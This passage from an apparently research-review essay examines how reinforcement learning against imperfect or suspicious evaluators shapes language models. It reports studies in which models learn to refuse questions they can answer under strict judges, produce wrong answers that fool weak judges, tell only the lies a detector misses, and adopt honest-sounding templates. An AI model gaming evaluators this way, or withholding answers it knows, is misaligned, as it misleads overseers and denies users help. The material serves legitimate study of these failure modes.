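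The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason freely on a harder variant of the maths problems, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap reached only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge slightly underestimated the model's accuracy. The effect also varied by chance. With Gemma 3 as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five training runs.

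Wang used separate judges, so we can see how much a better judge helps. The table shows his results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Source of the reward | Judge's AUC before training | Accuracy on new problems | Answers accepted |
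|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.70 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | | 61% → 65% | |

Each judge accepted more answers over time, but none made the policy detectably more accurate. The two weakest judges made it much less accurate. Better judges limited the loss, and the best one in the table kept accuracy about the same. On a larger set of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6).

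An even smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, didn't clearly improve with the answer key either, so its failure to learn can't be attributed to the judges. But the judges can explain why it got worse, since its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with the smallest judge, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and stayed at about 32% with the answer key.

A judge's size did not reliably predict how well it resisted wrong answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. Training the smaller policy against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters then raised false acceptance from 16% to 47% for Qwen, from 28% to 76% for Llama, and from 27% to 89% for OLMo.

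Wang's setup probably exaggerates the problem compared with commercial training, because the judges answered yes or no without reasoning and there was no KL penalty. A leading model from 2026 acting as the judge would also simply solve these arithmetic problems. The results are more relevant to questions the judge can't answer, which are where developers most need a judge.

### Convincing errors without any training

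This effect can occur without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then choose among them based on which ones it judged correct. With one program per problem, the share the model judged correct exceeded the share that worked by 20 percentage points. When the model chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

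For example, suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong, but 10% of its wrong answers are good enough to convince the judge. Among 16 independent answers, there is an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that at least one is convincing, and the judge will select a convincing one if it exists. The model hasn't learned anything, and it doesn't need to represent the judge's weaknesses or target them.

RLHF starts from the same kind of selection, since a rater picks the more convincing of two outputs. Some of the increase in false acceptance after training may therefore come from errors the model could already make and now makes more often. These experiments don't establish that the model gained a new skill, although the phrase "learning to mislead" suggests it did.

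Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found evidence for this view in programming. He trained small models on 250 programming tasks and rewarded one group for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated ones. The original tests let many faulty programs through. When Zhang audited the programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, about 48% turned out to be genuinely wrong. (Most of the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests.)

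The share of faulty programs that earned a reward was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, models trained with the weak tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower than those trained with the stronger tests. Zhang's analysis rules out a disadvantage larger than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

Weak tests did far less harm in Zhang's experiment than weak judges did in Wang's. One likely reason is that even three tests check what a program does, so improving the program is still a good way to pass them. But the two experiments also used different tasks and models, and Zhang trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps. Zhang's results don't contradict Wen and colleagues' human study, because he measured whether faulty programs passed the tests, not whether people found them convincing.

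### What carries over to new questions

An evaluator's mistake does more damage if the model generalizes from it to other questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

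Models memorised the wrong answers that a judge had rewarded. A judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. A judge that believes a false claim will therefore probably teach the model that claim without making it better at deceiving the judge about other things.

A trusting judge still did general harm by removing the incentive to admit ignorance. At its ordinary threshold, a Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, so answering nearly always brought more reward than the guaranteed 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Llama trained on this judge's verdicts gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained on the answer key. This is the expected effect of a rater who is 80% confident in answers they can't check, as in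 the earlier example with a fixed reward for "I don't know".

The form of an answer carried over to new questions much more readily than its content. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to them in all eight training runs. A change in form can also help. Llama trained with an OLMo judge began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and got right a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

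Very short answers leave little room for persuasion, but the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task were whole paragraphs with quotations. A policy can learn to quote, give figures and avoid contradicting itself on every question, including new ones. If evaluators take those features as signs of a right answer, they will approve more wrong answers to new questions as well.

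## Suspicious evaluators: where the pressure goes instead

If trusting evaluators reward convincing errors, developers might try to make them more suspicious. A suspicious evaluator gives unsupported claims less credit, so the model gains less by making them. But the evaluator still can't check the answers, and the model still gains from anything that relieves the evaluator's doubt.

### The argument, step by step

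The argument applies mainly to evaluators who rate one output at a time, because general distrust cancels out of comparisons. It runs as follows:

1. An unsupported claim earns less from a suspicious evaluator than from a trusting one.
2. Some features raise an evaluator's confidence even if the evaluator can't check them. Examples are a quotation, a precise figure or a careful tone. Their effect depends on how strongly the evaluator associates them with right answers, whether or not that association is correct.
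3. Training makes higher-scoring outputs more common, especially those that the starting model already produces fairly often.
4. Training on a suspicious evaluator's scores therefore moves the model towards the cheapest thing that relieves doubt, which may not be better work.

The claims about reward and training follow from the mathematics in the earlier sections. Experiments support the claim about unchecked features. For instance, in Wen and colleagues' reading task, an evaluator cited a model's invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The conclusion is mostly an inference. Lang and colleagues' simulated agents changed their behaviour when the rater became more suspicious of silent logs, but no published experiment appears to have trained language models on evaluators who differed only in how much they trusted the model.

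When two behaviors earn the same reward, training mostly increases the one the starting model already produces more often. Suppose the starting model makes a bare claim 78% of the time, adds superficial support 20% of the time, and properly works out the answer 2% of the time. The evaluator can't tell superficial support from proper work, so either one adds 0.3 to the reward. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of each, relative to a bare claim, by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. It gives superficial support 77% of the time and does proper work 8% of the time.

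Proper work has become nearly four times as common, so suspicion has done some good. But superficial support is still ten times as common as proper work, as it was at the start. To make them equally common, the evaluator would have to give proper work an extra 0.23, which requires a way to recognise it.

### How much apparent evidence is worth

Suppose an evaluator starts with confidence p and thinks a feature is L times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. Seeing the feature then raises their confidence by

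gain = L·p / (1 + (L − 1)·p) − p

The table shows the gain for a feature with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Confidence beforehand | Confidence after seeing the feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 33% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.03 |

The gain is largest at p = 1 / (1 + √L), which is one third when L is 4. An evaluator who almost completely trusts the model has little doubt to remove, and one who almost completely distrusts it won't be swayed by a single feature. Moderately suspicious evaluators therefore reward apparent evidence most.

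Deeper suspicion shifts the reward towards evidence that looks stronger. One example is a feature that the evaluator thinks is 81 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. For an evaluator who starts at 50%, this feature is worth 0.49, about 1.6 times as much as the weaker feature in the table. For an evaluator who starts at 10%, it is worth 0.80, nearly four times as much.

These figures assume that the reward equals the evaluator's confidence. If the evaluator instead approves any answer when their confidence is above 50%, the feature with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes the decision only when the prior is between 20% and 50%.

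The peak also moves if the evaluator counts a missing feature against the answer. Suppose the evaluator expects the feature in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the answer is right ends up at 80% with the feature and 20% without it, a difference of 60 percentage points. The difference is 16 points for one who starts at 95% and 28 points for one who starts at 10%. It is now largest at 50%, so an evaluator with no strong opinion of the model can create the strongest incentive to include the feature.

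### What a model can do about doubt

Doubt can push a model towards several kinds of behaviour, depending on what earns reward and what the model can already do.

| Outcome | When training favours it | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | Right answers earn clearly more than wrong answers that look similar | Language models rewarded for correctness |
| Excess justification | The model can supply real evidence that satisfies the evaluator but costs the user more than it is worth | Simulated agents only |
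| Hedging or refusal | A vague answer or "I don't know" earns more than a definite answer | Language models trained with strict AI judges, for refusal |
| Imitated honesty | The evaluator takes a certain manner as a sign of honesty, and wrong answers can have it too | Limited signs in training with lie detectors |

Hedging raises the reward because a vaguer claim is more likely to be true. A suspicious evaluator might give "The bridge opened in 1857" a 30% chance of being right and "The bridge opened in the 1850s" a 70% chance. If the reward is the evaluator's confidence in the answer, the vaguer answer scores 0.40 higher. A trusting evaluator might give the same answers 90% and 97%, a difference of only 0.07. The incentive to be vague is weaker if the evaluator also rewards useful detail.

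A model may combine these strategies, for instance by hedging on one question and inventing support for its answer to another. An evaluator who learns to distrust one strategy may only lead the model to rely more on another. If quotations stop raising the evaluator's confidence, the model gains nothing by adding them, but it can still gain by declining to answer.

### Does suspicion make people better judges?

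Suspicion would be more likely to lead to better work if it helped evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. The warning in Nahar, Seo and colleagues' experiment helped people notice fabrications, many of which were recognisable from general knowledge. In studies of lie detection, people usually have no such knowledge and must judge a statement by how it looks and sounds, and suspicion seems to help them much less.

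Most people lean towards trust. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people normally take statements as true without considering the alternative. They begin to doubt when they notice something like an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, people believed about 61% of true statements and 52% of lies, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

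Police investigators seem inclined to disbelieve suspects who deny a crime. In *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario watched videos of eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, who all denied involvement. Forty students also watched, half of them after training in interrogation techniques. The investigators were no better than the students at telling lies from the truth, but they were more confident. People with more training and experience were also more likely to call a suspect deceitful.

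Those results don't show whether investigators expect lies in general or guilt in particular, because a guilty suspect who denies a crime is also lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions to separate the two. They recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they hadn't committed, then played ten of the confessions, half of them false, to 61 students and 57 investigators.

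| Judges | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Average confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62.9% | 46.1% | 6.21 |
| Investigators | 63.8% | 67.1% | 7.35 |

The investigators accepted more of the false confessions than the students did, so they were biased towards guilt. If they had expected lies, they would have rejected more confessions than the students.

The researchers then told a new group of 20 investigators that exactly half the confessions were false. The share that investigators judged true fell from 65.4% to 51.5%, close to the correct 50%. Their accuracy was still only 48.5%, no better than guessing, and they remained more confident than students. Correcting their expectations removed the bias but didn't enable them to tell true confessions from false ones.

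Investigators' expectations may serve them better at work than in this test, since false confessions are probably much rarer outside the laboratory. The inmates may also have been unusually good liars. Even so, the results suggest that suspicion can make evaluators gullible about anything that fits it. A rater convinced that a model hides its mistakes might believe its admissions too readily. Training could then reward admissions of mistakes the model never made, although nobody appears to have tested this.

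### How strict judges teach refusal

Yue and Vance provide the clearest evidence of how doubt affects training. Their models earned a reward of 1 for an accepted answer or a guaranteed 0.5 for "I don't know". Lenient judges gave the models little reason to admit ignorance, so the researchers made the judges stricter by raising how likely an answer had to be correct to win approval.

Strictness and suspicion are different, but they can produce the same verdicts. At its strictest, a Qwen judge accepted Llama's answers only if it gave them a probability above about 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. A judge with a 50% threshold would give the same verdicts if it were suspicious enough to divide its odds on every answer by 49. For example, the Qwen judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 96%, or 24 to 1. Dividing those odds by 49 lowers the probability to 33%, so the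 suspicious judge would also reject the answer.

The experiment consisted of 814 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each run trained the model on 750 short factual questions and tested it on about 750 others. The five main judges had 8 to 13 billion parameters and had no access to reference answers.

Yue and Vance noticed that strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. They wrote a separate test on the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. The table shows Llama's results after training with the Qwen judge on questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. True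 reward is the reward recalculated from the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Grader | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | True reward | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, threshold 50% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge, threshold 80% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Judge, threshold 94% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge, threshold 98% | 0.4% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |

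Stricter judging reduced wrong answers, but it also taught Llama to refuse questions about nearly all the former capitals it knew. Under four judges at their strictest setting, Llama refused 89 to 98% of these questions and 1 to 6% of those about present-day capitals. Qwen refused 53 to 82% of the questions about former capitals. Strictness explains only part of this. When the researchers instead used an answer key that rejected right answers at random, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former capitals and Qwen refused 19%, although the models refused as often overall as those trained with the judges.

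The models could still give most of the answers they had withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had declined to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Lack of knowledge also doesn't fully explain why the judges rejected right answers. On another set of questions, the strict Qwen judge could itself answer at least two thirds of the ones where it had rejected a right answer.

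### Twelve verdicts

The loss came from very few training examples. Only 17 of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers.

Yue and Vance tested whether these verdicts caused the refusals by copying a strict Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changing only its verdicts on the 12 answers. In the separate test, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when the grader had accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it had rejected four, and 97% when it had rejected all 12. Qwen's refusals rose from 15% to 76%.

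The effect was as striking with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Rejecting the 12 answers raised Llama's refusal rate on former capitals from 5% to 90%, while it refused only 6 to 8% of the ordinary PopQA test questions. A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate would see almost nothing wrong.

Expected reward may explain part of Llama's response. If the five questions it got wrong earned almost nothing, answering these questions earned an average of about 0.71 (12/17) when the grader accepted all 12 right answers. When the grader rejected four of them, the average fell to about 0.47 (8/17), slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". But a rule based only on expected reward did not account for the differences between the judges.

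Llama also refused to give answers that its judge would have accepted. At its strictest, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day ones. The judge's rejection rates differed in degree, but Llama's refusals came close to a rule of answering only about present-day states.

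### When judges share a doubt

A jury of judges did not prevent the loss. Yue and Vance trained models on the majority verdict of all five judges, at the same strictness as before. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet Llama still refused 95% of the former-capital questions and Qwen 85%. The judges came from different developers but rejected many of the same answers. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

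Strict judges tended to reject answers to questions that asked which country a place was in, as well as answers about capitals. On new country questions that Llama almost always answered correctly before training, it refused 83% after training with the judges, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Even an answer key can teach a model to refuse questions if it marks right answers wrong. On the NQ-open question set, the key marked more than a third of right answers wrong because they didn't match its short reference strings. These errors were spread across many kinds of question, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of all new questions. In four of six runs, Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

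Better-informed graders avoided the problem with former capitals. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge refused none of the former capitals they knew. A grader with no outside knowledge also did fairly well. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the model to each question and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Training on this vote scored about as well as training with the answer key, and the models lost only 9 to 11% of the former capitals. But for one of the six combinations of model and question set, the threshold of 20 was too low, and finding a better one requires some questions with known answers.

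Keeping the judge lenient and raising the reward for "I don't know" was less successful. When the researchers raised that reward from 0.5 to 0.85, the Qwen model still answered most of the questions about capitals, but it answered 33% of the PopQA test questions wrongly, compared with 16% when they used the answer key with the same reward.

These experiments show that evaluators' doubts about a kind of question can lead a model to refuse it, at least when refusing has a guaranteed reward and the answers are short. They don't show that longer answers would change in the same way. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in judges' verdicts on open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster by category, so Yue and Vance didn't train models on those verdicts. Human raters may also share doubts, but the experiments don't show whether those doubts would have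 the same effect.

### Penalising suspected lies

Suspicion should work better when it responds to real signs of lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a detector that reads a language model's internal activity. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an executive asks an educational app whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, while the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

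The researchers trained the detector on a small share of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. They simulated the human evaluators with a fixed rule that assigned a value of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to a lie the detector missed, and −1 to a lie it caught. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the simulated evaluator preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie to the truth only 12% of the time.

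If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. Once t exceeds a third, this is less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth. But a model that tells only the lies the detector misses always earns 2. A better detector leaves fewer of these lies, but each one still earns more than the truth.

In practice, training could produce either honest or evasive models. When the policy learned by trying out its own answers and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, over 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive. That is far above one third, so the policy must have favoured lies that the detector was likely to miss. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest starting model. They also lied much less when they learned only from a fixed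 set of answer pairs, which gave them less chance to learn what the detector missed.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models had more accurate detectors and tended to lie less before reinforcement learning began. The researchers did few runs with the largest model.

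Another version saves the work of reviewing flagged answers by having the evaluator reject everything the detector flags, true or false. Models trained this way were about as honest as those trained with a trusted evaluator reviewing the flagged answers, at least with sensitive detectors. This version is closer to ordinary suspicion because it penalises truthful answers that merely look deceptive. Such false alarms were rare when the detector had learned from the same kind of data. But a detector for Qwen models that had learned from a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies.

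Hollinsworth and colleagues measured deception but did not measure which truthful answers the models stopped giving. If most of the false alarms were about one subject, training might teach a model to avoid that subject, much as Llama learned to avoid former capitals.

Both studies found signs that models learned to sound honest. With a very weak KL penalty, the deceptive answers in Cundy and Gleave's experiment settled into a single template that opened by sounding cautious. In the later study, the smallest Qwen model began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a phrase announcing a disclosure. Many of those answers were truthful, and the researchers think the model had found a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. Because the evaluators were simulated, neither study shows whether this style would make people trust an answer more.

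## When a demand for justification separates right answers from wrong ones

An evaluator who doubts an answer can ask the model to justify it. Distrusting all answers equally doesn't change which of two outputs a rater prefers, but demanding justification can, because answers with support then score higher than answers without it. Whether this rewards right answers depends on what the support is and whether anyone looks at it.

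A justification is anything an answer offers in support of its claim. Suppose a model tells a tenant that their lease lets them leave after six months. If it quotes clause 14 and the tenant has the lease, the quotation is evidence they can check. If it cites a court ruling, the tenant could look that up too, but the evidence remains unchecked if they don't. If it says that landlords often include such clauses to attract tenants, it has only given an explanation, which the tenant can't check against the lease. A tenant who checks nothing may well find the court ruling the most convincing.

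In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a user's check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, someone who wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts can compare its entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms. Questions that only ask the model to clarify can suggest what to check next, but the replies add no evidence. The researchers also point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a plausible account of its reasoning isn't evidence either.

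### Talk, cost and disclosure

Economists have studied the same problem with people who know more than their audience and want to persuade it, such as sellers and job applicants. *Signaling Games* (2007) gives three examples. Someone can leave a message, which costs almost nothing and can have any content. A manufacturer can pay for a celebrity endorsement, which is expensive but presumably easier to get for a good product. A graduate can show her diplomas. She may leave some out, but it is reasonable to assume that she hasn't forged any.

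The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it and the audience can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey some information if the speaker and the audience want similar things, but less as their interests diverge. Training on approval is an extreme case, because an approved answer earns the model the same reward whether it is right or wrong. If "I have double-checked this" raises the score, training will make the sentence more common in both right and wrong answers, so an evaluator who understood this would ignore it.

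The endorsement is a costly signal. In Spence's 1973 job market model, employers can't observe ability, but education is harder for less able workers. Suppose a degree is worth 10 to any worker, but costs an able worker 6 and a less able worker 12. Only able workers get degrees, so employers can identify them by their degrees, even if the education teaches them nothing. If the cost to less able workers falls to 8, everyone gets a degree and employers learn nothing from it.

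A demand for justification separates right answers from wrong ones only if the justification is harder to produce when the answer is wrong. Requiring a long justification doesn't meet this condition, because a model can write 300 words for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. Requiring a program to pass a demanding set of tests comes closer, since a faulty program will usually fail some of them.

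The diplomas are an example of disclosure, where a suspicious audience can do very well. Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. Each seller has a certificate of the true quality and can show or hide it.

1. If every seller hides the certificate, buyers pay 2.5, the average quality.
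2. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 can get more than that by showing theirs, so they do.
3. Buyers now know that a seller without a certificate has quality 1 or 2, and pay 1.5.
4. The seller with quality 2 therefore shows the certificate too, and only quality 1 remains hidden.

Buyers who assume the worst about any product without a certificate end up knowing every product's quality. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A buyer who follows the argument will wonder which comparisons the salesman left out.

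The result assumes that sellers can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If forgery costs nothing, the seller with quality 1 will show a certificate for quality 4, and so will every other seller. With no certificates missing, buyers gain nothing by assuming the worst about missing ones, and they go back to paying 2.5.

In the single model of Frechette (2017), when the sender can't commit in advance to what they will reveal, an audience learns nothing from unverifiable messages and everything from verifiable ones. Verification may not have to rule out all misreporting. In Escudé (2026), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, senders can misreport their findings to a limited extent, and a maximally sceptical audience still learns everything the senders have discovered.

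The premise also explains why suspicion partly worked on Lang and colleagues' NumPy agent, which had to install the software to produce a log of a successful installation. A language model isn't limited in this way if it can write "installation successful" without running anything.

### When wrong answers come with support too

A demand for justification can lose its value during training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers come with support, but only 20% of the wrong ones do. Support has a likelihood ratio of 4, so an evaluator who starts out 50% confident in an answer should be 80% confident if it is supported. The table shows what happens when an evaluator accepts every supported answer and rejects the rest.

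| Stage | Right answers with support | Wrong answers with support | Likelihood ratio | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Partway through | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| After training | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| After training, with checks that expose three quarters of the support for wrong answers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

By the end of training, the evaluator who checks nothing accepts 80% of all answers, and those answers are no more likely to be right than an answer picked at random. Writing and reading the support takes time and effort but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator also rejects 20% of the right answers because they lack support. An evaluator who hasn't noticed the change remains 80% confident in each supported answer.

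Checking restores the original likelihood ratio in this example because evaluators stop counting support for a wrong answer once they find that the support isn't genuine. The example assumes that evaluators never reject genuine support by mistake. A later section considers whether checking a random sample would be enough.

In practice, adding checks has drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the evaluator rejects a claim if any check fails, so each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If, on each check, there is a 95% chance that the model responds adequately and the evaluator carries out the check correctly, a true claim has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten checks. More checks also leave less effort for each one. The researchers therefore look for a number of checks large enough to catch false claims but small enough to let true ones through.

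The numbers in the table are invented, and real training could turn out differently. If support is much easier to find for right answers, a model may learn to look for support first and then choose the answer it supports. The share of right answers, which the example holds fixed, would then rise. How often this happens depends on how easily the model can produce support for a wrong answer that looks just as good.

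### What happens when people question a speaker

People often question a speaker they doubt. Levine and McCornack (2002) report in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* that earlier research found probing questions don't make people more accurate at recognising lies. Questioning does make a speaker seem more honest, both to the questioner and to people who are only watching, which Levine and McCornack call the probing effect.

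They consider three possible explanations. The first is that speakers notice the suspicion and adapt their behaviour to appear honest. The title of a 1996 reply to Levine and McCornack, *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction*, suggests that researchers were already arguing about this in the 1990s. The second explanation concerns the speaker's or listener's confidence, and the third concerns rules of thumb people use to judge honesty. For example, someone who thinks questioning exposes liars may conclude that a speaker who gets through it is telling the truth.

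Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have made much the same mistake in reading too much into finding no contradiction. Answering a question without being caught in a contradiction is evidence of honesty only if liars manage it less often than honest respondents do.

Something similar happens when people question an AI model. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on "consultancy", in which a model argues for an answer, the wrong one half the time, and a less capable judge can ask it questions. Judges were less accurate with a single consultant than when two models argued for opposing answers. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Without a second speaker who has a reason to point out what the consultant left out, the judge has to think of the right question alone.

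### Answering to a known audience

The probing effect concerns the listener, while research on accountability examines whether people reason better when they expect to justify their judgements. Whether they do depends heavily on the audience.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views, and haven't committed to a position, will save effort by adopting one the audience will accept. People who don't know the audience's views have to prepare for several possible objections, so they think more carefully. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for ways to defend it.

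Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. Job experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise the information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

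Training resembles the less favourable conditions. The policy learns from thousands of verdicts by an evaluator, so the evaluator is like an audience whose views are known. A model that answers before explaining is like a person who has already committed to a position. These are only analogies, since a policy doesn't worry about looking foolish.

### Explanations that raise confidence without improving judgement

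Experiments with language models show that explanations can make people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

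People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5, and the data moderately favour there being no real difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

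Much of that information reached people when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the model's "I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" matched its internal probability, and in this subset people judged the answers more accurately. This worked because the researchers tied the wording to that probability, which the model couldn't adjust to please the reader. Since "I am sure" also raised people's confidence, training a model on their confidence would reward it for using the phrase every time, and the phrase would no longer indicate how confident the model was.

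The same gap between confidence and accuracy appeared when people predicted a model's behaviour instead of judging its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

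Real evidence can have a similar effect if people don't weigh it properly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their confidence was low without help, but with help it averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgement was wrong. Retrieved passages made people more confident than explanations did, for both right and wrong judgements.

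Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argued for false conclusions. They asked 589 Americans to rate how true 20 news headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, then showed them an AI system's verdict on each and let them revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

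In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. This extra effect did not depend significantly on how much people trusted AI, so distrust gave no clear protection against it.

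Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers, who had not preregistered this comparison, suggest that novelty or emotional content may be the reason. Another possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings.

Explanations with bad logic were less persuasive when the headline was false. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict than when it did, but there was no significant difference for true headlines. Logic is the only part of an explanation that readers can check without outside information, and a valid argument from an invented fact would pass that check.

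Even careful researchers can approve a wrong explanation. One example in the earlier version counts the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. Every member of the team had independently confirmed that the explanations were accurate. This was a trivia item, so the error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

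### Training models to be easy to check

The best case for demanding justification comes from research in which the demand includes a penalty for convincing errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family (the prover) to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check.

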